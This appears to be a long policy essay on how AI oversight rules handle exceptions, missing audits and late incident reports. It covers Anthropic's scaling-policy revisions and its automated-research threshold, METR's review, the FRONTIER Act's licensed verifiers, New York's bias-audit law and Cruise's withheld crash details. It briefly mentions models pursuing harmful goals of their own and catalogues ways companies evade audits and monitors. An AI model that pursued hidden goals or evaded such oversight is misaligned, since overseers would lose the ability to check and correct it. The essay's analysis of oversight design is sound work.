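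Agencies reclassified three systems, but FedScoop could find only one waiver, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department didn't consider high-impact anyway. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct. Two were for versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, reclassifying a system frees it from all seven practices, and nobody has to certify the decision again each year. If reclassifying a system is easier than getting a waiver, an overseer should expect agencies to reclassify many systems and grant few waivers.

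The agencies that didn't reply are a bigger concern. One of them, Homeland Security, uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and confirm their identity by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the app met the requirements, had a waiver or was running in breach of the order. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so someone the app misidentified couldn't sue under it.

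### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the 2025 version kept that wording.

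Anthropic loosened some of the details. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by an insider would add little to that danger.

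On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that set this requirement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update to the policy so far.

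Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that their most capable models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

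Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can contain the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
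| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless, or nobody knows how careful it is | No commitment to delay |

The last row is my reading of what the other three leave out.

The policy doesn't list that situation, although it is probably the most likely one and the one where a delay would cost the company most. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

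OpenAI has also made its commitments depend on what competitors do, but in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, and further development of any that still scored "critical". The April 2025 revision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Models at the high level need them before release, and models at the critical level also need them during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

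Under that revision, OpenAI holds a model back by default but can make an exception if a competitor is careless. Anthropic goes ahead by default and has to delay only if its competitors are well behind or careful. If nobody can establish what competitors are doing, the safeguards stay in place under OpenAI's wording but not under Anthropic's.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Twice the normal rate means two years' normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows by a factor of 9 in a normal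 year and about 81 in a year at the doubled rate.

In April, Anthropic said that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't meet this test, since that doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In July, it excluded cases where AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Both changes made the test harder to meet, although Anthropic described the first as a clarification.

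On November 5, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July 15.

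Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. He found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. It called for the following:

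- ambitious research projects on security
- comprehensive records of the company's AI development, with AI searching them for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of how its models behave
- an internal team better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- published risk reports, with outside review

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. But the policy sets no deadline for putting the other measures in place once the threshold is met, and it doesn't require a pause if they are late, so the default is fail-open.

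Even the promises to delay may not have applied yet, because they depend on a "highly capable" model. That means a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold or that it will imminently develop. The company had just written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed it. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company before those promises applied to any of its models.

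### Why exceptions come near the deadline

Keeping a promise to stop costs a company much more than making it. In an invented example, a company sees a one-in-ten chance that it will ever have to pause, which would cost $100 million, and expects the promise to earn it trust worth $30 million. The promise has an expected cost of $10 million, so it is worth making. If the company does have to pause, keeping the promise costs the full $100 million. Breaking it would leave the company $70 million better off than pausing, even if it lost all $30 million of that trust.

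Anthropic had far more than that at stake in November. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. A pause would have hurt that sale immediately, and the strangers it might have protected would never have known they were in danger.

Saltzer and Schroeder relied on complaints to correct wrongful refusals, but complaints also put pressure on whoever has to enforce a stop. A Chief AI Officer who switches off a popular tool will get complaints from colleagues the same day. EU legislators faced similar pressure when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules days before the rules were due to start.

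Competition makes the pressure worse. A company that pauses loses customers to its rivals, and if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the pause prevents little harm. Each company can make this argument about the others, so they may all continue even if they would all prefer to stop together.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also examine a rule most closely, and find its faults, when it is about to apply to them.

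### When a revision reflects learning

Anthropic (2026) defended the February rewrite as based on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. For example, it had found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. An Anthropic employee argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

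Some revisions can be improvements, as when the NRC stopped treating a late reactor test as a failed one. Anthropic has also tightened parts of its policy. In April 2026, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that the earlier policy led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he complains that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it now relies on arguments that it judges reasonable itself instead of firm barriers to release.

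The criticism is strongest on the promise to pause. AI companies were already competing before 2026, and the earlier policies allowed for that. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the commitment before testing it. But it did so openly and explained why, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it when the time came to pause.

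The weaker policy may also have made Anthropic more candid. Announcing in November that it had met the threshold had little consequence for the company, because no pause followed. If the rule had required a pause, the company would have had a strong reason to decide that the evidence was still unclear, and the definition was loose enough to allow that. The share sale also gave it a reason to be open, since investors can sue a company that hides an important risk. Nobody can tell from one case which reason mattered more, but companies are likely to admit crossing a threshold less often when they judge this themselves and the admission would require them to stop.

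### Making exceptions harder to abuse

The easiest remedy is to publish waivers. M-25-21 already requires this, and a published reason gives journalists and Congress something to check. It works only if agencies comply, which several hadn't done when FedScoop asked, and only if it covers every way of avoiding the rule. OMB could publish a single list of the high-impact systems that agencies had stopped, waived or reclassified since the last inventory, and name the agencies that sent nothing. Developers could similarly publish a record of changes that shows the old wording beside the new, as Anthropic does. The evidence behind a decision is harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

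An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect. M-24-10's extensions had expiry dates, but the government replaced the memorandum before they ran out. The waivers in M-25-21 are weaker. The Chief AI Officer has to certify them every year, but the memorandum doesn't specify what happens if the officer misses a certification. A better rule would end each waiver automatically on its annual certification date and allow only one renewal without new evidence. An agency could still try to get around these limits, but it would have to ask for a new rule.

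Both remedies still leave the decision to people who would be worse off if the system were stopped. Under M-24-10, OMB decided on extensions, so the decision was made outside the agency. But OMB isn't neutral, since it told agencies in M-25-21 to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" to AI. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within but also reports to Congress, might be more willing to refuse an extension.

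Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust, but both must approve any risk report that justifies going ahead mainly because competitors' models are also dangerous. This puts an outside check on the argument that is most tempting under pressure, although the trustees would depend largely on Anthropic for their information.

A legislature could take the decision away from the company entirely. California's SB 53 does this only in part, because it holds developers to safety frameworks that they may rewrite. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

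In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but now proposes legally binding speed limits for all AI companies, to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without restraint (Amodei, 2026). This would address the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its own commitment, at least among companies the law can reach. A common limit would also remove much of the commercial disadvantage of obeying it.

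An outside decision-maker may be slow to answer, so it also needs a default. The NRC's rule for late waivers, under which the reactor shut down, is a good model. A similar rule for AI would require an agency or developer to request an exception a month or two before the deadline, leaving time to refuse it and prepare a safe stop.

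## Failed, missing and avoided audits

A company that never has its AI system audited may not have to give written reasons, as a federal agency must when it wants a waiver, and people outside the company may not notice. A company that expects bad results therefore has a strong reason to avoid an audit.

When an audit falls due, four things can go wrong, and they need different defaults:

- Nobody does the audit. The overseer has learned nothing about the system, so the default should depend on why. An employer whose auditor is running late could have a few weeks in which a recruiter checks every rejection. An employer that never booked an auditor shouldn't get that time.
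- The auditor does it badly, for example by testing an old version of the software. Once the overseer finds out, it should treat the system as unaudited, and allow time for a new audit only if the company didn't cause the mistake.
- The audit finds a fault. The response can be narrow because the auditor has identified the problem. If a hiring tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, the employer can switch off that part and keep the rest.
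- The audit reaches no conclusion. If the company withheld data, the overseer should treat the audit as missing. If too few people from some group have applied for anyone to tell, the employer could keep the tool under human checks while it collects more data.

New York City's Local Law 144 has a clear rule for only the first of these, because it sets no pass mark.

### Audits that nobody could find

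The law also leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule the other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than the applicant's experience can decide for itself that it needs no audit, without telling anyone.

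*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for the audits and notices the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. To take two invented figures, if 30% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 out of about 117 had complied, or 15%. If only 5% did, 18 out of about 20 had complied, or 90%. Neither the students nor an applicant could tell from outside which was the case. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit doesn't show whether an employer owed one.

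Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

The good results could mean that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair, or that employers with bad figures didn't publish them. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them may be part of the explanation.

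### What the state comptroller found

The state comptroller's December 2025 report shows that the city was doing little to detect non-compliance. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. Like Wright's students, the auditors probably couldn't draw firm conclusions because an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

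The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that employers who decide the law doesn't cover them have no reason to post a notice. Their applicants don't learn that software scored them, so they don't know to complain.

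WilmerHale reports that the department has since become more aggressive. If so, it may bring more cases about hiring tools, but it would still have to find out which employers use them.

### When no audit costs less than a bad one

An employer deciding whether to have an audit can compare two costs. Let A be the price of the audit, B the cost of a bad result and f the employer's own estimate of the chance of one. Let M be the penalty for having no audit and d the chance of getting caught. On cost alone, the employer will have the audit only if

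A + fB < dM

Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $20,000 and a bad result would lead to $500,000 in discrimination claims. Under the city's actual penalty schedule, a year of daily use without an audit could bring fines of about $546,000. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is about $55,000.

| Employer's chance of a bad result | Expected cost of having the audit | Expected cost of skipping it | Cheaper choice |
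|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45,000 | $55,000 | Have the audit |
| 20% | $120,000 | $55,000 | Skip it |
| 100% | $520,000 | $55,000 | Skip it |

When only employers who are confident of the result have their tools audited, published audits will look good even if many tools are unfair. This could explain the pattern Wright and colleagues found, but their data can't show whether it does.

An overseer most needs to see the audit that a company is sure it would fail. For that company f is 1, so it will get the audit only if dM exceeds A + B. Defaults should therefore never leave a company better off with a missing audit than with a failed one, after allowing for the price of the audit and the chance that nobody notices its absence.

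As written, New York's law follows this rule, because it makes using a tool without an audit unlawful and attaches no consequence to a bad audit result. It no longer follows the rule once lawsuits and weak enforcement are taken into account. With the figures above, the city would have to catch 95% of employers without audits before the most worried employer would find it cheaper to have an audit than to go without.

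The city could also make a bad result less expensive. If an employer that published bad figures and fixed the tool within 90 days faced $100,000 in costs instead of $500,000, catching 22% would be enough. But the discount would have to come from officials' fines, not from the claims of applicants whom the tool had already treated unfairly. The remaining costs should also be high enough to give the employer a reason to fix the tool.

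### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would put more of the pressure on the auditor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations. The details below come from the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, so some may have changed.

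That text would create two separate checks.

| | Compliance audit | Verifier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do its framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
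| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | A competent outside auditor | An organisation with a government licence |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

A developer passes the assessment if the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. This criterion is vague, but it at least defines what counts as passing. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law because the verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes.

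If a verifier finds a fault, it recommends corrective action. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate, and the opinion must reach the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report.

These steps don't expressly require the developer to fix anything, so the default after a failed assessment is fail-open. A developer could respond on time with a weak plan, receive a critical opinion and keep its model running. The department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could close this gap. Until then, the model would stop only if the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order.

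A developer that doesn't hire a verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make it comply. The same daily fine applies if it refuses the verifier access to its records, staff or systems. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise turn a failed assessment into an inconclusive one by withholding the relevant files. The verifier must also describe any important limits on what it could examine.

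The duty to hire a verifier, however, begins a year after the department first licenses an organisation with room for a client. If the department never licensed one, no assessment would ever fall due. Once it did, every developer above the threshold would have a year to find a verifier, even if that organisation could take only one client.

### What the threat of losing a licence does to an auditor

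Under the July text, the department must withdraw a verifier's licence if models it verified don't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction and not from the verifier's own poor work.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises this power to revoke licences when a verifier's work doesn't hold up. The power gives verifiers a reason to look hard for faults. New York City can't revoke bias auditors' licences because it doesn't license them.

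The licence matters even more because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury that the verifier caused by willful misconduct. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, which could not be revoked in part.

This gives the verifier a strong reason to warn too much. Suppose (with invented numbers) that its licence is worth $200 million in future fees, and that adding a warning to a report costs it $1 million in extra work and annoyed clients. If the warning would protect the licence, the verifier benefits from adding it whenever the chance of a failure is above 0.5%.

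Too many warnings make each one less useful. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. If a careful verifier flags four of those and five harmless ones, 44% of its warnings are correct. If a nervous verifier flags all five and 60 harmless ones, only 8% of its warnings are correct, and officials will soon stop reading its reports closely.

The bill limits this to some extent, since a verifier can protect itself only by identifying the actual fault and recommending a fix that would have worked, not by writing that "risks remain". But a verifier could recommend so many expensive fixes that no developer would carry out all of them, and after a failure it could point to whichever one the developer had skipped.

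The department could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings and estimate how likely each is to cause serious harm. The July text already lets the department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If other experts can rarely reproduce a verifier's serious warnings, the verifier should have to explain itself, just as it should after missing a fault.

The threat of losing their licence could also make verifiers refuse difficult clients. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $200 million, and a developer's model has a 10% chance of a failure that the verifier would miss. Taking the job then carries an expected loss of $20 million, so the verifier would do better to decline a fee of $15 million. The developer it turned down might be reckless, or might have built a model that existing tests don't cover well.

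If every verifier refused to work with a developer, the developer could owe $1 million a day for not hiring one. The July text has no exception for this. The department could assign a verifier or, because there are so few frontier labs, might be able to do the assessment itself. An assigned verifier should keep its licence if it did competent work, even if the model later failed, because it didn't choose the client.

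Verifiers could still be too lenient. Only a few developers would be big enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. A missed fault might also not come to light for years. A verifier worried about both its licence and its client could write long warnings about problems that are easy to fix and say little about a fault that would delay a launch.

### Choosing the auditor and the question

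The July text includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. For the yearly compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Verifiers would also have to meet conflict-of-interest rules to get a licence. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

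The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

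The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Measurements of chimney smoke are also much easier to recheck than judgments about catastrophic risk. Still, a regulator could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Fathom prefers competition between verifiers, which should improve their methods if developers want the best assessment but will reward leniency if developers want the gentlest one.

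A company can also commission several audits and publish only the best. Suppose auditors use different data, so a hiring tool would do badly in 70% of audits and well in the rest. An employer that commissioned three independent audits would have a 66% chance of getting at least one good result to publish. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder to do with verifiers' assessments, because the department receives each report at the same time as the developer. New York could get much of the same benefit by requiring auditors to register each audit with the city before starting it.

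Narrowing an audit's scope can hide bias as effectively as skipping the audit. New York's bias audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Employers can also share an audit that pools their data. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool, and the impact ratio for women (their selection rate divided by men's) is 0.9 at nine of them and 0.6 at the tenth. If all ten select men at the same rate, the pooled ratio is 0.87, so the tenth employer can publish a reassuring audit even though the tool works badly for its own applicants.

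The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has a similar weakness, because it measures a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The largest developers would also need a verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate, but a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years wouldn't. The July text does require the department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the weakness would matter less if those were strict.

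### When METR contradicted Anthropic

METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress had sped up. It also estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

METR's work combined two of the four situations. METR found a fault in the report, but it couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research by mid-July.

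Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, but no pause followed. The timing suggests that the review mattered but doesn't prove it, because the company gave a different reason for the disclosure and was also preparing its share sale.

METR's review still left the public better informed. Without it, the August report would have stood, and outsiders would have had little reason to doubt it. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

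The FRONTIER Act would have set a timetable for a correction like this. A verifier that decides a developer's earlier statements to the department are no longer accurate, or are seriously misleading, must report it within seven days. The department must receive the developer's response, and the verifier's opinion of that response, within 21 days after the developer receives the report. METR's review came out about three months after the report it criticised. Much of that time may have gone into the analysis, which the bill wouldn't shorten.

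Anthropic also faced more embarrassment than if it had allowed no outside review. A less open company could conclude that it should give its next reviewer less access, or choose one with less expertise. Voluntary reviews therefore depend on companies accepting a disadvantage that their competitors can avoid.

### The December 31 deadline

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The safety accord they signed on September 29 had no dates, but on December 3 they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force.

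Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what is due:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
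| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The accord isn't binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalty for missing the deadline. A company without an auditor on January 1 could keep training and selling its models. Officials could criticise it publicly or use another power, as they did when they applied export controls to Anthropic in June, but the accord wouldn't trigger either response.

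Meeting the deadline may not mean much either, because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 with an auditor that starts work in the summer and looks at one product, while a company that hired a demanding auditor early could have bad findings to explain by then.

ARI and its allies anticipated this problem in their September letter to the Senate. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps towards transparency but argued that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

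Even within a voluntary accord, each company could publish by January 31 its auditor's name, the systems the auditor will examine and the date of the first report. Journalists and investors could then see whether a company had hired an auditor for show, and they would know when to ask for the results.

### Applying the ordering rule

The ordering rule gives different answers for the four cases.

| Case | If there is no audit | If the audit goes badly | Which is cheaper for the company? |
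|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Tool is unlawful, with daily fines if the city finds out | No penalty under the audit law, but a risk of discrimination claims | Often no audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Up to $1 million a day and a possible court order | Published findings and a written response; a stop only if the danger is imminent | A bad audit, unless it would lead to a stop |
| METR's review of Anthropic | The company's own report stands | Public contradiction, but no required pause | No review |
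| SI Force accord | No penalty | No set consequence, but possible embarrassment | No audit |

The FRONTIER Act does best, but it fails for the most dangerous models because the fine for going unassessed is $1 million a day. The smallest developer that would need a verifier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day. If it expects an assessment to reveal something that would get its main model suspended, it is better off paying the fine, at least until a court orders it to hire a verifier. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the fine is less than 2% of daily revenue.

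A larger fine would help, but changing the default would address the problem more directly. The law could automatically restrict a model once its assessment was, say, 30 days overdue, even if the Secretary had not found an imminent danger. The developer could end the restriction by completing the assessment. The July text already forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which is mostly a list of addresses, owners and contacts. A missing safety assessment seems to warrant at least as strict a rule.

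The 30-day grace period allows for slow auditors, but it seems to break the ordering rule, because it briefly leaves an unaudited company better off than one that has failed. The nuclear rule for missed tests does the same. The grace period is reasonable as long as the company still has to do the audit, because then a delay can't hide a bad result permanently. It should be available only to a company that booked its auditor on time and has no specific reason to expect a bad result, and it shouldn't be renewable.

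Inconclusive and careless audits need a place in the same order of consequences, or companies will use them to avoid stricter limits. If an inconclusive audit led to milder limits than a failed one, a company expecting to fail could withhold data until the auditor gave up. An audit that is inconclusive because of the company should therefore have the same consequences as a missing one. A company that cooperated fully could keep operating within whatever limits the evidence supports. OpenAI's lack of a definitive test for long-range autonomy could be such a case. Until a better test existed, a regulator could let the model write code but not work unsupervised for days at a time.

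None of this affects a company that decides the rule doesn't cover it. The FRONTIER Act reduces that problem by using computing power, revenue and spending to decide who is covered, all of which officials can check. New York would need something simpler, such as requiring every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it claims to be exempt, why. Most employers could do this in a few minutes. An employer hiding a covered tool would have to make a false statement in writing, and the department would have a list of claimed exemptions to check.

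## Missing incident reports and the incentive to stay silent

A rule that a system must stop running when an incident report is late may never take effect, because a city can't list the accidents that companies have kept quiet about. Missing audits are easier to find, since the city can list the employers that owe one and check which haven't had it.

Stop rules can also discourage companies from reporting accidents. A company that expects to lose its system for months after a report has a strong reason to stay silent.

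### When silence pays

Let R be what it costs a company to report an incident, q the chance that the overseer would find out anyway, and S the penalty for concealment. On cost alone, the company will report only if

R < qS

Suppose q is 0.3 and S is $1 million, so that silence costs the company $300,000 on average. The company will keep quiet if a report would trigger a $5 million shutdown, but it will report if doing so would cost only $200,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time.

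An overseer can try to change any of the three numbers.

| Lever | What it would take to get a report despite the $5 million shutdown | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Make reporting cheaper | R below $0.3 million | Some reports reveal a system that the overseer really does need to stop |
| Make discovery more likely | Not possible with this lever alone, since even certain discovery costs only $1 million | Many incidents have no outside witnesses |
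| Raise the penalty | S above about $16.7 million | Laws cap fines, and some companies couldn't pay |

If the overseer would also order the shutdown after discovering the incident, the company risks losing the $5 million even if it stays silent. It then reports if R < q(R + S), so a penalty of about $11.7 million is enough. That is still far above the $1 million maximum fine in California's SB 53.

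The Cruise case was messier than the model, in which someone at the company knows about the incident, works out the costs and decides whether to report it.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

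The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of the next few weeks, in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the state. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at those briefings, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

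| Audience | What it learned from Cruise on October 3 |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | A bad connection spoiled the video and nobody mentioned the dragging; Cruise sent the full video later that day, but its written report left the dragging out |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A bad connection probably spoiled the video and nobody mentioned the dragging; the full video came ten days later |
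| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call with no mention of the dragging; Cruise's employee says he offered the video, and the CPUC analyst says he didn't |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They watched the full video several times, asked about the second movement and got answers |
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the taxi hit the woman |

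The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In the three weeks before that, Cruise had kept running driverless cars with the same software fault.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two kinds of grounds for the suspension: the cars weren't safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, which amounted to a restricted mode.

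Financial penalties for the withholding came later. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge had asked why it shouldn't pay the full amount. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise paid $1.5 million over two reports that omitted the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

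| Consequence | What it answered |
|---|---|
| $8 million settlement with the pedestrian | The crash |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | The crash |
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Both |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | The withholding |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | The withholding |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | The withholding |

The three penalties for withholding total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement reported in SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The suspension harmed Cruise far more. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide and cut 24% of its staff, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024, though the suspension wasn't its only reason.

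The most expensive consequence for Cruise, the suspension of its permits, was a response to both the crash and the withholding of information, so other companies can't tell how much Cruise would have saved by being honest. If the DMV would have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, Cruise would have lost three weeks of business by briefing it frankly on October 3. If the DMV would have accepted a quick software fix, Cruise's silence led to a suspension it could have avoided. A regulator could make this clearer by issuing two orders, one that ends when the company has fixed the fault and another that ends when it has fixed its reporting. The DMV's questions for reinstatement covered both subjects, but it issued a single suspension with no set length.

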